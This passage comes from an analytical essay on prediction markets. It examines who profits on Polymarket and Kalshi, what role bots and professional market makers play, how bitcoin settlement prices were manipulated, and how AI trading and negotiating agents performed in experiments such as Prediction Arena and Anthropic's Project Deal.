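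The initial fee rate is unclear. Bitquery's *Polymarket built a casino. Almost all of the players have left* (2026) puts fees in the short crypto markets at $91.5 million for January to March, while Armani puts them at $17.8 million after subtracting refunds. Bitquery also reports that the fee rate halved in May, when Polymarket moved to a new version of its exchange. But if Armani is right, takers had been paying only about 0.7% of the money traded, so the rate may have risen in May to Bitquery's figure of just over 1%.

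### Makers win, but bots lose?

*Who Wins and Who Loses in Prediction Markets?* (Akey, Grégoire and colleagues, 2026) analysed 588 million trades on Polymarket. Among users who made money, the top 1% took 76.5% of the profits. Successful traders tended to be makers, and unsuccessful ones takers. An earlier version, covered by Edelstein (2026) in *Study*, put the top 1%'s share at 84% and reported that 70.8% of users had lost money. Three of the researchers have since said that about 40% of users make money, according to Investments & Wealth Review's *Predictably Unprofitable* (2026).

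Being a maker suits bots, because a maker has to keep its prices up to date. Bitquery checked all markets that both opened and settled between 11 and 19 August 2026, and its results did not support the conclusion that bots are taking money from people.

| | Bots | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Wallets | 3,362 | 84,417 |
| Result before fees | −$473,000 | +$772,000 |
| Fees | $2,349,000 | $4,628,000 |
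| Result after fees | −$2,822,000 | −$3,856,000 |
| Share of wallets that finished ahead | 34.4% | 37.8% |

Before fees, the bots lost a little money to the other wallets. (The bots' losses should equal the other wallets' gains, and the $299,000 difference is a small error in the reconstruction.) After fees, both groups lost money, on average about $840 per bot and $46 per other wallet. The other wallets' trading gains covered only a sixth of their fees.

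The table appears to leave out Polymarket's rebates to makers. If Polymarket still returned up to a quarter of its fees in August, the rebates totaled at most $1.7 million. Even if bots had received all of that, they would still have lost about $1.1 million.

Akey and colleagues' result and Bitquery's can both be right, because a group can contain most of the big winners and still lose money overall. Suppose ten bots win $50,000 each and 990 bots lose $600 each. The ten winners make $500,000, the others lose $594,000, and the bots as a group lose $94,000. The ten winners would still stand out in any study of the most profitable accounts.

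In the August data, bots were under 4% of the wallets, but they were about one in seven of those that made more than $10,000 and one in six of those that lost more than $1,000. Investments & Wealth Review's summary notes that the biggest winners and losers both act as makers. In Bitquery's study of the short crypto markets, a wallet called uninformedfloww traded in more than 15,000 markets in about a week, almost always as a maker, and lost more than the week's most successful wallet made. Presumably, faster or better-informed traders had accepted its offers at moments that were bad for it, which is the usual risk for a maker. The most successful wallet paid heavy fees, which are charged only to takers, and still made a net profit of tens of thousands of dollars.

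The studies also cover different periods and markets. Akey and colleagues' data run from November 2022 to March 2026, so most of it predates the fee. Bitquery's test covers nine days and excludes any market that lasted longer, such as those on elections. Over such a short period, a few bad bets by large bots could have made the difference between a small loss and a small gain. Bitquery's table also counts bots as people if they were slow or stopped at night, so some of the $772,000 may belong to bots.

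Posting an offer doesn't guarantee a good result. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* examines bets on unlikely outcomes, bought at under 10 cents. Held until settlement, they would have lost an estimated 19 cents on the dollar, although the estimate is too uncertain to rule out no loss. Such losses also appeared when the buyers had posted their own offers. Some takers do profit. Yellow's *Polymarket's Top 1% Wallets Pocket Half Of $16M Politics Gains, Research Shows* cites an analysis of political markets in which 0.26% of the winning takers made almost half of that group's profits.

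In the short crypto markets, 31% of wallets finished ahead over about a week in August. The typical wallet that played a single market lost 96 cents, and the typical wallet that played more than 500 lost $102, or at most 20 cents a market. The heaviest players, many of them probably bots, therefore lost much less per market than those that played only one. Bitquery presents these figures as proof that playing more makes things worse, which is true of the total loss but not of the loss per market.

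### Riskless profits from mismatched prices

Some traders profit without predicting anything, by buying sets of shares that cost less than they are certain to pay out. Saguillo and colleagues looked for these sets and estimate that traders made about $40 million from them between April 2024 and April 2025.

Sometimes the prices within one market don't add up to a dollar. Suppose a football match can end in a win for Team A, a win for Team B or a draw, and shares in the three results cost 45, 30 and 20 cents. A trader who buys one of each pays 95 cents and is sure to receive a dollar.

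In other cases, the prices in two markets are inconsistent. Suppose a share in "Team A wins" costs 50 cents, while the price of "Team A wins by at least two goals" implies a 53% chance. Team A can't be more likely to win by at least two goals than to win at all. A trader can buy Yes in the first market for 50 cents and No in the second for 47, paying 97 cents in all. The pair pays $2 if Team A wins by one goal and $1 otherwise.

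These trades carry some risk, because another trader may take one of the offers before the set is complete. Speed therefore matters, which gives bots an advantage, though Saguillo and colleagues didn't separate bots from people. The $40 million came from whoever sold the shares too cheaply, who could have been a person or another bot. Other users benefited, because each such trade makes prices more consistent with each other. Traders made these profits before Polymarket charged a fee. A taker who pays more than 5 cents in fees for the three football shares loses money.

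### Pushing the price of bitcoin

Some traders found a way to influence the result of the five-minute bitcoin markets. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) studied these markets after their launch on 12 February 2026. Each market settled on the price of bitcoin at a single moment, taken from a service that combines prices from many exchanges. A trader could buy shares on Polymarket and then trade enough bitcoin on Binance to move that price.

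Here is how it could pay, with invented numbers. Ten seconds before the end, bitcoin is a few dollars below its starting price, and an Up share has a 45% chance of winning. A trader who holds 50,000 Up shares buys $2 million of bitcoin, which raises the price slightly and lifts the chance of Up winning to 65%. The shares are now worth $10,000 more on average. The bitcoin price soon falls back, and the trader sells the bitcoin at a loss of 0.05%, or $1,000.

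Dai and colleagues found several signs of this on Binance. After the five-minute markets launched, the imbalance between buying and selling in the last ten seconds of each market rose by about 50%. The rise was nearly four times as large when the outcome was close. In those cases, about a quarter of the price movement reversed within ten seconds, which suggests that the traders weren't acting on real news.

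They then picked out the roughly 1,600 markets with the most unusual last-second trading. A side that looked at least 90% certain to win normally lost 1% of the time, but it lost 34% of the time when last-second trading in these markets went against it.

| | Result in the suspicious markets |
|---|---|
| 821 suspected manipulators | +$8.2 million |
| Retail traders | −$7.6 million |
| Market makers | −$0.6 million |

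Dai and colleagues identified the suspected manipulators by their profits in these markets, so the first row was bound to be positive. Some of the 821 may just have been lucky. But as a group they only broke even in other markets, and events in August provide stronger evidence.

In July, Bloomberg reported on a first version of the study, and Polymarket announced a change. From 7 August it settled these markets on the average price over the last 30 seconds, and from 14 August over the last 60. A push that lasts ten seconds now moves the settlement price by a sixth as much as before. The unusual trading on Binance largely disappeared, and the pushes that remained no longer changed who won. Dai and colleagues applied their test to the 79 days before the switch and found 921 suspected wallets. Those wallets made $7.4 million in that period and $8,000 in the next 79 days.

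Software probably placed many of these trades, which had to arrive within seconds at all hours, but the study doesn't separate bots from people. Its results also affect how to interpret Bitquery's data, which cover nine days in August, after the change. A test in the spring could have shown people doing worse.

Polymarket stopped the manipulation without having to identify anyone, much as batch auctions could end the races on stock exchanges.

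### The informed minority

Researchers at London Business School and Yale tested whether individual accounts won more consistently than luck would explain. Wilkins reports their results for 1.7 million accounts in *If You Bet on Polymarket, This New Study May Cause You Physical Pain*. Only 3.14% of accounts showed skill, and they took more than 30% of the profits. Over two-thirds of all accounts lost money. The researchers conclude that Polymarket's prices are accurate because of "the wisdom of an informed minority".

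Casual bettors benefit somewhat from this skilled minority. If informed traders have already moved a share to the right price, someone who buys it on a hunch loses, on average, only the spread and the fee. But the size of the skilled group is uncertain. Akey and colleagues found that traders who did well in one month were only modestly more likely to do well in the next, and they warn that even this may result from how they selected their sample.

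Bets on the American midterm elections of November 2026 had similarly uneven results. More than half of the Polymarket accounts that placed them lost money, and the top 1% took 91% of the profits, or roughly $23 million, according to CBS News' *Most Polymarket users lost money betting on the U.S. midterms, report finds*.

A small share of accounts had also placed most of the money. In the congressional markets, 1% of wallets did 68% of the trading, according to the Anti-Corruption Data Collective's *Gambling on Democracy* (2026), which covers the period up to August. Hosseinzadeh, Hosseiny and Jafari found in *Political Orientation and Participation in Prediction Markets* (2026) that 1% of wallets did 79% of the trading on Polymarket as a whole. Accounts that bet so much more than others would take a large share of the profits even if they were no more skilled.

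We can learn little about bots from the midterm losses. People trade election shares for months before the result, and bots do only about a sixth of the trading more than a week before settlement. If that holds for the midterms, a few accounts can take nearly all the profits without bots dominating a market. The midterms were also a small part of Polymarket's business. TickFoundry's *The midterms are 3% of Polymarket* (2026) puts election markets at 3.4% of trading in the month before the vote, down from 77% in the same month of 2024.

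### Did the bots drive people away?

Bitquery checked how many of the wallets that bought shares in the short crypto markets in February 2026 were still buying in the same markets in August. Only 3.6% were. From this and the bots' growing share, Bitquery's census concludes that people leave while programs stay, because programs don't get bored.

Polymarket lost most of these customers from its short crypto markets, but the figure doesn't show why. It includes everyone who bought in February. Some of them were bots, and the typical bot in Bitquery's census ran for only four months. A person who moved on to football bets or opened a new wallet also counts as having left. August's count stops on the 18th, so it misses anyone who traded only later in the month.

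If losses to bots had driven people out, winners should have been more likely to stay than losers. Bitquery checked this for wallets that played between 10 and 17 February:

| Result in February | Wallets | Still buying in August |
|---|---|---|
| Won more than $10 | 10,962 | 7.2% |
| Won $10 or less | 13,379 | 3.2% |
| Lost $10 or less | 22,106 | 3.1% |
| Lost $10 to $100 | 23,489 | 4.8% |
| Lost more than $100 | 15,830 | 7.2% |

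The biggest losers stayed just as often as the biggest winners. People who play a lot tend to have bigger wins and losses and are more likely to keep playing, which probably explains much of the pattern. The table gives no evidence that losses pushed people out, but it doesn't rule that out, because heavy players might have stayed even longer if they had lost less.

Many people would have stopped in any case. The typical stake in one of these markets was under $3, and it is easy to give up a novelty that takes five minutes to try. Day trading takes more money and effort, yet only about 8% of people who began it in Brazil lasted more than 300 days.

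A sportsbook would be a useful comparison because its customers bet against the company rather than against one another's bots. Sportsbooks often limit or ban customers who keep winning, as Finance Magnates' *100,000 Polymarket Wallets Lost at Least $1,000, Bloomberg Analysis Shows* points out, while Polymarket lets them stay. If a sportsbook lost a similar share of its small, casual customers in six months, bots probably wouldn't explain why such customers leave Polymarket. If it kept many more of them, bots would be one possible explanation, along with fees and the speed of the game.

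The timing doesn't point to a single cause either. Trading in the short crypto markets kept growing for two months after the fee began in January, helped by the launch of the five-minute markets in February. It peaked at $1.12 billion in March and had fallen to $420 million by July. Bots already did more than half of the trading in February and March, when people were still joining in large numbers.

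The public record also allows a rough check for unravelling. About 86,000 wallets played the short crypto markets between 10 and 17 February, and 28% finished ahead after fees. In the same week of August, about 34,000 wallets played, and 31% finished ahead. So a typical player's chance of winning didn't fall after most of the others had left. The comparison is imperfect because Bitquery may have overstated fees in February, and so undercounted that month's winners, and because the share of winners doesn't show how much the losers lost.

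People who left these markets may have kept using Polymarket. Trading across the exchange rose 23% in the month before the midterms, mostly because of sports, according to TickFoundry. A better test of whether bots drive people away would track wallets that placed their first bet in the same month, some in five-minute markets and others in slow markets with fewer bots. If bots were the cause, newcomers to the fast markets should leave Polymarket sooner than newcomers to the slow ones who staked and lost similar amounts.

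## Kalshi: ordinary bettors against professional market makers

Kalshi is a prediction market like Polymarket, but it is a regulated American exchange. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which oversees futures trading, licensed it in November 2020, and trading began in 2021. By April 2026 it had 89% of the American market, according to Fortune (2026). Kalshi's public data show each trade's price and which side was the taker. Unlike Polymarket's, they don't identify the accounts, so researchers have mostly compared makers with takers. Many of the makers are professional trading firms that Kalshi recruits and rewards.

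### How Kalshi pays for liquidity

Kalshi's *Initial Market Maker Program Terms and Conditions* (2024) require participating firms to quote prices to both buyers and sellers during set hours, with a maximum spread and a minimum size. Kalshi's *Help Center* lists reduced fees, different position limits and enhanced access among the benefits. In 2025 it listed the makers as available for 98% of each hour in about 30 groups of markets. Nobody could do that by hand, so these makers almost certainly use software.

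For most of the sports markets on that list, the commitment covers only the time before the game, so people who bet during a game can't count on a designated maker being there. News arrives fastest once play begins, which is when a maker's prices are most likely to be out of date.

*The House Always Wins, Even on House-less Kalshi* (Davis-Diver, 2026) describes how Kalshi courts trading firms and hedge funds. Susquehanna, one of the largest firms that trade with their own money, was the first to sign up, in April 2024. Kalshi advertises that it has no "house" and doesn't win when its customers lose, but its affiliated trading company, Kalshi Trading, can win when they lose. Kalshi replies that the affiliate is a separate company, and that strict barriers stop it from seeing private information about the exchange.

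Kalshi has several other ways to pay for trading:

| Programme | Who can take part | What earns a reward |
|---|---|---|
| Liquidity Provider | Firms with a market-maker agreement | Quoting prices in a particular group of markets |
| Liquidity Incentive | Most American members | Keeping orders waiting near the best price |
| Volume Incentive (September 2025 to September 2026) | Most American members, but not contracted makers | Trading more |

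Kalshi's *Liquidity Provider Program* uses auctions in which each firm names the smallest payment it would accept for quoting. A 2026 list has nine groups of markets, including city temperatures, music streams and words that Donald Trump might say. Six of the groups have only one provider, which has little reason to offer better prices than Kalshi requires.

Ordinary members can earn a combined $1 to $1,000 a day in each market through Kalshi's *Liquidity Incentive Program*. Kalshi checks the waiting orders once a second and rewards those that are large and well priced, even if nobody accepts them. The program also suits software better than people. Someone who leaves an order in place overnight earns rewards, but a bot may accept the order after news has made the price wrong.

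Professional makers have some protection against that. Kalshi cancels their orders if their connection drops, and its membership agreement acknowledges that such tools may give them an advantage over other members, as Davis-Diver reports. In August 2026, CFTC staff signalled closer scrutiny of exchanges' filings for programmes like these, according to *CFTC Advisory on Incentive Programs for Prediction Markets* (Larsen, Molesworth and colleagues, 2026).

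### Makers, takers and long shots

In *Makers or Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) examined Kalshi's prices from 2021 to April 2025. They used 46,282 contracts that stayed open for at least a day and had at least $1,000 of trading. For each contract they recorded the last price before the market closed and, where possible, the price at the same time on each of the previous ten days. Counting both sides of each trade gave them 313,972 purchases.

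After fees, the average return was −31.46% for takers and −9.64% for makers, who paid no fee at the time. Both averages can be this negative in a zero-sum market because they give every purchase equal weight, however much it cost. Suppose a Yes contract costs 5 cents and wins 3% of the time. The buyer loses 2 cents on average, or 40% of the stake. The person on the other side pays 95 cents for No and gains 2 cents on average, or 2.1%. The average of −40% and +2.1% is about −19%, although no money has left the market.

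On Kalshi, people who bought contracts for 10 cents or less lost over 60% of their money on average, while those who paid more than 50 cents made a small profit. Takers bought more of the cheapest contracts than makers did, but makers who bought them also lost money, as on Polymarket.

Bürgi and colleagues reproduce the pattern in a model that gives makers no advantage in speed or information. Its traders disagree about the odds, and those with the strongest opinions accept a worse price to be sure of getting the bet. If people also slightly overestimate small chances, both sides overpay for long shots. Takers would then lose to makers even if every maker were an amateur.

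Another study, which Davis-Diver cites, found that takers lost an average of 1.12% a trade and makers gained the same amount. Takers had been winning in Kalshi's early days, before institutional makers arrived. The professionals may have caused the reversal, but Kalshi's customers also changed, and casual newcomers might have lost to any competent opponent. A court ruling let Kalshi offer election contracts in October 2024, and many new users joined. The Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, notes that the flow of money from takers to makers grew sharply after that.

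### Returns by number of trades

*Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* uses account records that Kalshi supplied for its election markets between 4 October and 5 November 2024. About 193,000 people traded in those markets. The returns below are measured after fees, as a share of the money traded.

| Trades per user | Share of users | Share of volume | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
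| 1 | 13.0% | 0.1% | −55.9% |
| 2–10 | 57.4% | 1.9% | −9.6% |
| 11–100 | 24.3% | 4.7% | −9.5% |
| 101–5,000 | 5.1% | 14.6% | −1.6% |
| More than 5,000 | 0.2% | 78.7% | +1.5% |

As on Polymarket, the number of trades is only a rough guide to automation. Reaching 5,000 trades in that time takes about 150 a day, which a dedicated person could manage. Only about 30% of traders with more than 100 trades finished ahead, compared with about half of those with two to ten.

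The table also covers a single election. People who traded once put 73% of their money on Kamala Harris in the main presidential market, and she lost. A bet on Trump averaged about 57 cents on Kalshi, so anyone who split their money that way would have lost about 52%, whether they traded with a bot or a person. The heaviest traders put 64% of their money on Trump, which must have helped them. Most of their trading came from accounts that bet on both sides, and the study finds that two-sided traders with more than 100 trades paid roughly fair prices.

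The five groups together had a volume-weighted return of about 0.3% after fees. Traders in a zero-sum market can't make money as a whole, so the data may leave out some accounts that lost. The steady improvement in returns from top to bottom is more reliable than any single return.

### Half a billion dollars

The Roosevelt Institute's *Since Kalshi's Launch, Ordinary Users Have Lost Half a Billion Dollars* (2026) estimates that takers lost $583.5 million between July 2021 and mid-May 2026, including $371.6 million on sports. The estimate is based on more than 400 million trades worth over $32 billion, which puts takers' losses at about 1.8 cents for each dollar traded.

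The $583.5 million estimate treats every taker as an ordinary user, but some takers are professionals or bots. If those takers won $100 million, for example, the rest lost about $680 million. The estimate also leaves out anything that ordinary users won as makers, which would reduce their losses. One of the researchers told Davis-Diver that the takers' losses went to makers, which suggests that the estimate doesn't include fees. If so, takers lost more than $583.5 million after paying Kalshi.

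The institute also argues that people do worse on prediction markets than at sportsbooks. It cites a study in which the median prediction-market user lost 8% of the money they bet, against 5% for the median sportsbook user. The 8% loss is consistent with the figure of 1.8 cents because the median user bets little, and most of the money comes from heavy traders, who lose less or win. Davis-Diver describes a wider gap in a report by the equity researcher Jordan Bender, where the worst-performing quarter of users lost 28 cents per dollar on Kalshi and 11 cents on other gambling sites.

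The comparison is different for parlays, bets that pay only if several things all happen. Kalshi sends parlays to outside market makers, who price them. Sports Illustrated's *Who Is Really Winning on Kalshi Parlays According to the Data* reports that customers staked around $800 million on parlays in the first four months of 2026 and lost $117 million, or about 15 cents per dollar. Sportsbooks often keep more, over 18 cents.

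Kalshi initially called Bender's report "extortion". It generally defends itself against such criticism by saying that stock and commodity markets use market makers too. The Roosevelt estimate would be hard to update, because the data company Dune stopped offering the Kalshi records for free in May 2026 and began charging $40,000 for them. Dune denies that it did this in response to unfavourable coverage.

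### What professional makers offer

As with fast traders in futures, we can't tell from takers' losses alone whether professional makers have left them worse off. Bürgi and colleagues show the orders on Kalshi for a bet that American consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the announcement, Yes cost 32 cents and No cost 72, so the spread was 4 cents. Only $33.60 of Yes and $16.80 of No were available at those prices.

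Someone who bought 100 Yes contracts would have paid $32 for them, $2 more than at the midpoint, and a fee of $1.53 on top. A maker who cut the spread to 2 cents would have saved that person $1, or about 3% of the stake. A maker who offered more contracts at the best price would have helped anyone placing a larger bet.

Professional makers also quote prices for events that might otherwise have no market. Kalshi pays firms to cover hourly temperatures in New York, which suggests that few would do it otherwise. Some of these bets help people hedge a risk. Davis-Diver describes a California goat farmer whose labour costs could jump if a wage exemption expired. Susquehanna took the other side of a contract that would pay the farmer $500,000 if the law didn't change in time. The farmer would have struggled to find an amateur willing to risk that much.

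*What Happens When Institutional Liquidity Enters Prediction Markets* (Dalen, 2026) describes how to test whether small bettors share in these benefits. The test compares the quoted spread with the effective spread, which is twice the difference between the price a trader gets and the midpoint at that moment.

Suppose professional market makers arrive and the quoted spread falls from 6 cents to 4. If small bettors' effective spread falls from 6 cents to 5, they get half of the improvement. Dalen calls this share the pass-through, and would measure it separately in calm periods and when news breaks. A slow bettor might get better prices all week and then lose the savings in the minute after an inflation announcement.

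Public data are enough to calculate both spreads, but account records would make it much easier to identify which trades came from small or slow bettors. Dalen would compare markets that got professional makers at different times. Kalshi's auctions might make this possible because they assign makers to only some groups of markets, but Kalshi may choose groups where trading is already unusually thin.

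Dalen has so far tried the method only on simulated markets. With more institutional support, small, slow takers' costs fell by 5% in calm periods but rose by 3% when news broke. Informed traders' costs fell by 23% in calm periods and by 14% when news broke. Dalen built such differences into the simulation to check that the method could detect them, so they aren't evidence about Kalshi.

Even complete spread data would not measure what people lose by buying overpriced long shots, because a contract can have a narrow spread and still cost too much.

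### Are people leaving?

Monthly trading volume on Kalshi rose from $226 million in December 2024 to $6.6 billion a year later and $29.2 billion in June 2026, according to Sacra's company profile, *Kalshi*. Sacra estimates that revenue was still rising in October, after the World Cup had ended. Pew Research Center puts the combined volume of Kalshi and Polymarket at about $24 billion in April 2026, compared with an average of $14 billion a month bet at legal American sportsbooks in 2025. These totals aren't quite comparable because people can buy and sell the same prediction-market contract many times before it settles.

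Professional makers and bots account for part of Kalshi's volume, and some of the recent growth may come from its new crypto derivatives, which *Kalshi at $3.5B/year*, from Sacra, says trade about $7 billion a month without fees. It also says that the broker Robinhood, which supplied about a quarter of Kalshi's volume, now sends some World Cup bets elsewhere, so those customers may have left Kalshi without choosing to. Only Kalshi's own account records could show how many people trade there in 2026, for comparison with the 193,000 election traders of 2024.

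The number of users on Kalshi can rise even when many people are quitting. Fortune describes a customer named Burmeister, who started with a bet on a film's review score, moved on to baseball and lost over $2,000 in six months. If a customer like Burmeister quits and a newcomer joins, the number of users stays the same.

Suppose an exchange has 100,000 active users and 30% of them quit each month. It attracts 50,000 newcomers in the first month, and that number grows by 20% a month.

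| Month | Users who quit | Newcomers | Active users at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 50,000 | 120,000 |
| 2 | 36,000 | 60,000 | 144,000 |
| 4 | 51,840 | 86,400 | 207,360 |
| 6 | 74,650 | 124,416 | 298,598 |

The number of active users has almost tripled in six months, yet only 12% of the original 100,000 are still active. If no one new joined in the seventh month, the exchange would lose nearly 90,000 users, even though people were quitting at the same rate as before.

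Newcomers also protect the people who stay. If enough uninformed newcomers replace the people who leave, the informed share of traders doesn't rise, and market makers don't need to widen their spreads. The market could begin to unravel only when recruitment slowed.

Unravelling is therefore hard to detect on a fast-growing exchange, and Kalshi's volume can't show whether people are quitting because they lose to professionals. Kalshi could help answer that by publishing how many of each month's new customers are still trading six months later, and how much the others had lost by the time they stopped. Bender found that new customers lost more in their first three months on Kalshi than on sportsbooks, so those months would be the most useful to examine.

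## AI agents that trade for ordinary people

Most of the bots described so far belong to trading firms, poker sites or skilled programmers. In 2026 a large broker began offering bots to ordinary customers in the form of AI agents. These are programs built on a language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, that take instructions in plain English, look up information and place orders. An agent counts as a bot when it trades without its owner approving each order.

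In the betting model, people lost 4.5% of their stakes when bots placed half of the money. If they all had agents as good as the professionals' bots, nobody would have an edge and they would lose only the 2% fee. If there were no bots to begin with, the agents would leave people where they started, minus the cost of the agents. The gap closes only if the agents are equally good. If half of the stakes came from premium agents that beat basic ones by 3 percentage points, the edge would go to the owners of premium agents, who would lose 0.5% while owners of basic agents would lose 3.5%.

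### Six models with $10,000 each

In *Prediction Arena*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave six language models $10,000 each in real money to trade on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026. Every 15 to 45 minutes, each model received current prices and its own recent results, could search the web and make notes, and then decided whether to trade. It could put at most 15% of its account into one market, and nobody overruled its decisions. From 9 February, the models also traded on Polymarket.

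| Model | Kalshi return, 57 days | Kalshi trades | Bets held to settlement that won | Polymarket return, 28 days | Polymarket trades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 (Zhipu AI) | −16.0% | 361 | 31% | −0.1% | 95 |
| Grok 4.20, test version (xAI) | −20.0% | 424 | 52% | −1.9% | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | −20.5% | 452 | 48% | −0.4% | 127 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Anthropic) | −25.9% | 886 | 41% | −2.7% | 86 |
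| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | −30.5% | 664 | 29% | −1.8% | 155 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast (xAI) | −30.8% | 129 | 15% | 0% | 0 |

The win rates are for Kalshi, where all six models lost money. Models that did more research did no better, and the accuracy of a model's first bet in each market was a better guide to its results. Grok 4.20 was up 15.5% on 6 February after 17 days of good predictions. Five days later it lost 9% in just over five hours, when several related bets went wrong together.

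Between 71% and 97% of each model's settled bets on Kalshi were in weather markets, so the experiment mostly tested weather forecasting. The models were also always takers, meaning they accepted prices already on offer instead of posting their own. A trader who buys a contract at 50 cents and sells it soon afterwards at 48 loses 2 cents to the spread and about 3.5 cents to Kalshi's fees, or 11% of the stake in total. The models closed at least half of their positions early, so they often paid costs like these.

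Zhang and colleagues report that the six accounts lost an average of 22.6% on Kalshi between 9 February and 9 March, but 1.1% on Polymarket. The Kalshi figure looks too high for a single month. The accounts were down 13.8% on average by 14 February and finished down 24%, so in the last 23 days they lost about 12% of what was left.

That is still far more than the models lost on Polymarket, where they could search for any market instead of choosing from a fixed list. They may have picked better bets there, but they also traded less. Together they made about 17 trades a day, compared with 51 on Kalshi, and an account that holds mostly cash can't lose much. Many Polymarket markets probably still had no trading fee at the time.

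Four newer models traded pretend money for the last three days. On Kalshi, GPT-5.4 gained 1.2%, Claude Opus 4.6 lost 0.1%, GLM-5 lost 4.1% and Gemini 3.1 Pro made no trades. On Polymarket, Gemini gained 6% and Opus lost 10%. Three days is too short to rank them, and people can now trade with even newer models.

Frequent trading is costly for any agent without an edge. Arora and Malpani (2026), in *PredictionMarketBench*, replayed four Kalshi events from January 2026 with three kinds of trader:

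| Trader | Contracts | Return | Result per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 nano | 2,077 | −2.77% | −5.3 cents |
| A program that traded at random | 83 | −0.13% | −6.2 cents |
| A simple price rule | 714 | +1.67% | +9.3 cents |

GPT-4.1 nano, a small and old model, lost slightly less per contract than the random trader but traded 25 times as much. The price rule bought when a price fell well below its recent average and sold when it rose well above. It mostly traded as a maker, posting orders for others to fill, and so paid a quarter of the fees it would have paid for filling existing orders. Nearly all its profit came from one bitcoin event, so the result is weak evidence that such rules work.

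### What Robinhood sells

Robinhood first let customers connect their own AI agents in May 2026. On 29 September it announced Robinhood Agents, which are built into its app and can trade around the clock. By then, over 150,000 customers had opened accounts for agents, according to Robinhood (2026). Its chief executive, Vlad Tenev, presented the new products as tools once reserved for hedge funds and banks. Roberts (2026) reports in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* that customers can choose an OpenAI or an Anthropic model. The Chinese financial news site 金融界 lists the choices as GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol and Opus 4.8 in *Robinhood发布可离线自动交易的AI智能体，面向近3000万普通投资者* (2026). The article also describes a coming feature called Loops, which lets an agent repeat an options strategy while its owner is offline.

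It is too early for good evidence on customers' returns. Advisor Perspectives' *Robinhood’s AI Agents Won’t Help You Beat the Market* (2026) is sceptical, and notes that most people who trade individual stocks lose money or underperform. An agent could improve on that by trading less than its owner would. But boredom won't limit how often it trades, and frequent trading is expensive. In the test that placed the same orders through six accounts, buying and then selling at Robinhood cost 0.31%. At that rate, replacing all the owner's shares once a week would cost 16% a year. Trading options could cost more, since small investors tend to get poor prices on them.

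Comparing customers who use agents with those who don't would be misleading, because keen traders probably sign up first. Robinhood could measure the agents' effect more reliably by admitting customers from a waiting list at random and comparing them with those still waiting.

Agents also make it harder to measure how many people have left the market, as managed vaults do on decentralised exchanges. When a person hands an account to an agent, a count based on trading patterns could show that a human left and a bot arrived, even though the person's money is still being traded.

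People can also automate their trading by copying a successful account. Jia and Sun (2027), in *Beyond Profit Rankings*, studied this on Polymarket and found that followers struggle to reproduce a winner's profits. Suppose a skilled trader pays 40 cents for shares worth 44, and the order pushes the price up to 43. The trader can expect a 10% gain, but a follower who pays 43 can expect only 2.3%. A 1% fee would take almost half of the follower's gain.

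The follower may also have picked someone who was merely lucky. Jia and Sun simulated tests for skill and found that when the test ignored links between related bets, 12.5–39.4% of the accounts that passed had no skill. When the test allowed for those links, the share fell to under 1%.

### Same bike, different agent

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes how 69 employees let Claude agents trade their belongings in December 2025. Each person had $100 to spend and told Claude in an interview what they wanted to buy or sell. The agents then advertised, haggled and agreed on prices without consulting the employees. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and people exchanged the goods afterwards.

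Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once, though only one counted. Two versions gave everyone Claude Opus 4.5. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller and weaker model. For the same item, an Opus agent got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The average price was about $20. One broken bike sold for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent, but for $38 to the same buyer when Haiku was. People with Opus also completed about two more deals each.

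People with the weaker agent, Haiku, didn't seem to notice. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 preferred their Haiku results, a split that could easily be due to chance. Telling an agent to bargain hard made no clear difference.

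The participants were volunteers who worked for the company that makes both models, and many wanted to be nice to their colleagues, so the gap could be wider in a less friendly market. But the experiment compares the same people selling the same things, so it is good evidence that a better agent can get better terms. The average participant made 2.7 sales and 2.7 purchases, so having the weaker agent would have cost them roughly $14. A person could lose that much repeatedly without thinking of leaving the market, much as casual poker players can't tell how much they lose to bots.

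A strong agent still needs accurate information about what its owner wants. In Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), employees each brought a book to give away, and agents traded the books after a five-minute chat with each owner. When an agent compared two books, its choice matched its owner's preference 61% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Chen and colleagues cite the overall result, in which the 201 participants scored 0.55 out of a possible 0.89 on a measure based on their own rankings. Agents' imprecise information about people's tastes accounted for 85% of the shortfall. A wish for more money is easier to explain than a taste in books, but an investor also has to convey how much risk is acceptable.

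Owners might try to get better terms by making their agents stubborn. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) warns that this could prevent deals. Suppose a bicycle is worth $40 to its seller and $60 to a buyer. If the seller's agent refuses to accept less than $55 and the buyer's agent refuses to pay more than $45, there is no sale, and the owners miss out on a combined $20 of benefit.

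The rules of a market can also change how much people gain from having a better agent. Chen and colleagues simulated a prediction market in which Claude agents read the news for their owners. When the market paid its news monitor only for new evidence, owners of the stronger agents earned 12.5 units more per run than owners of the weaker ones. When it paid for every report, including repeats, the gap shrank to 2.9, which was not clearly different from zero. But a smaller gap doesn't always mean a better market. In a larger set of runs with simpler agents, paying for every report nearly tripled the number of contracts settled wrongly.

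### When sellers know more than buyers

In *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, Erlei and Meub (2026) used GPT-5.1 for both the customers and the sellers in a market similar to car repair. Each of four customers has a problem that is equally likely to be big or small, and only the four sellers can tell which. A cheap repair costs the seller 2 and fixes a small problem. An expensive one costs 6 and fixes either. A solved problem is worth 10 to the customer. A customer who stays out of the market receives 1.6. Sellers can cheat by doing the cheap repair when the problem is big, or by charging for the expensive repair after doing the cheap one.

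When the agents met only once and nothing restricted the sellers, customers almost always stayed away, as Akerlof's argument would suggest. They came only if sellers were told to maximise everyone's total payoff. When a rule required sellers to solve the problem, all the customers came.

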